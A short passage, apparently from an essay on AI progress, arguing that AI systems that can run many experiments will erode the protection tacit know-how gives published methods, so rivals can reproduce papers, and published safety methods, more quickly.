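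That delay may not last. METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic came from using AI to do research. An AI system that can run hundreds of experiments could find a missing setting or notice a reversed sign much faster than Matthew Rahtz could in 2018. If rivals also have such systems, tacit know-how will protect a published method for less time, and the paper will give them closer to everything they need to reproduce it. These systems should also help rivals get published safety methods to work.
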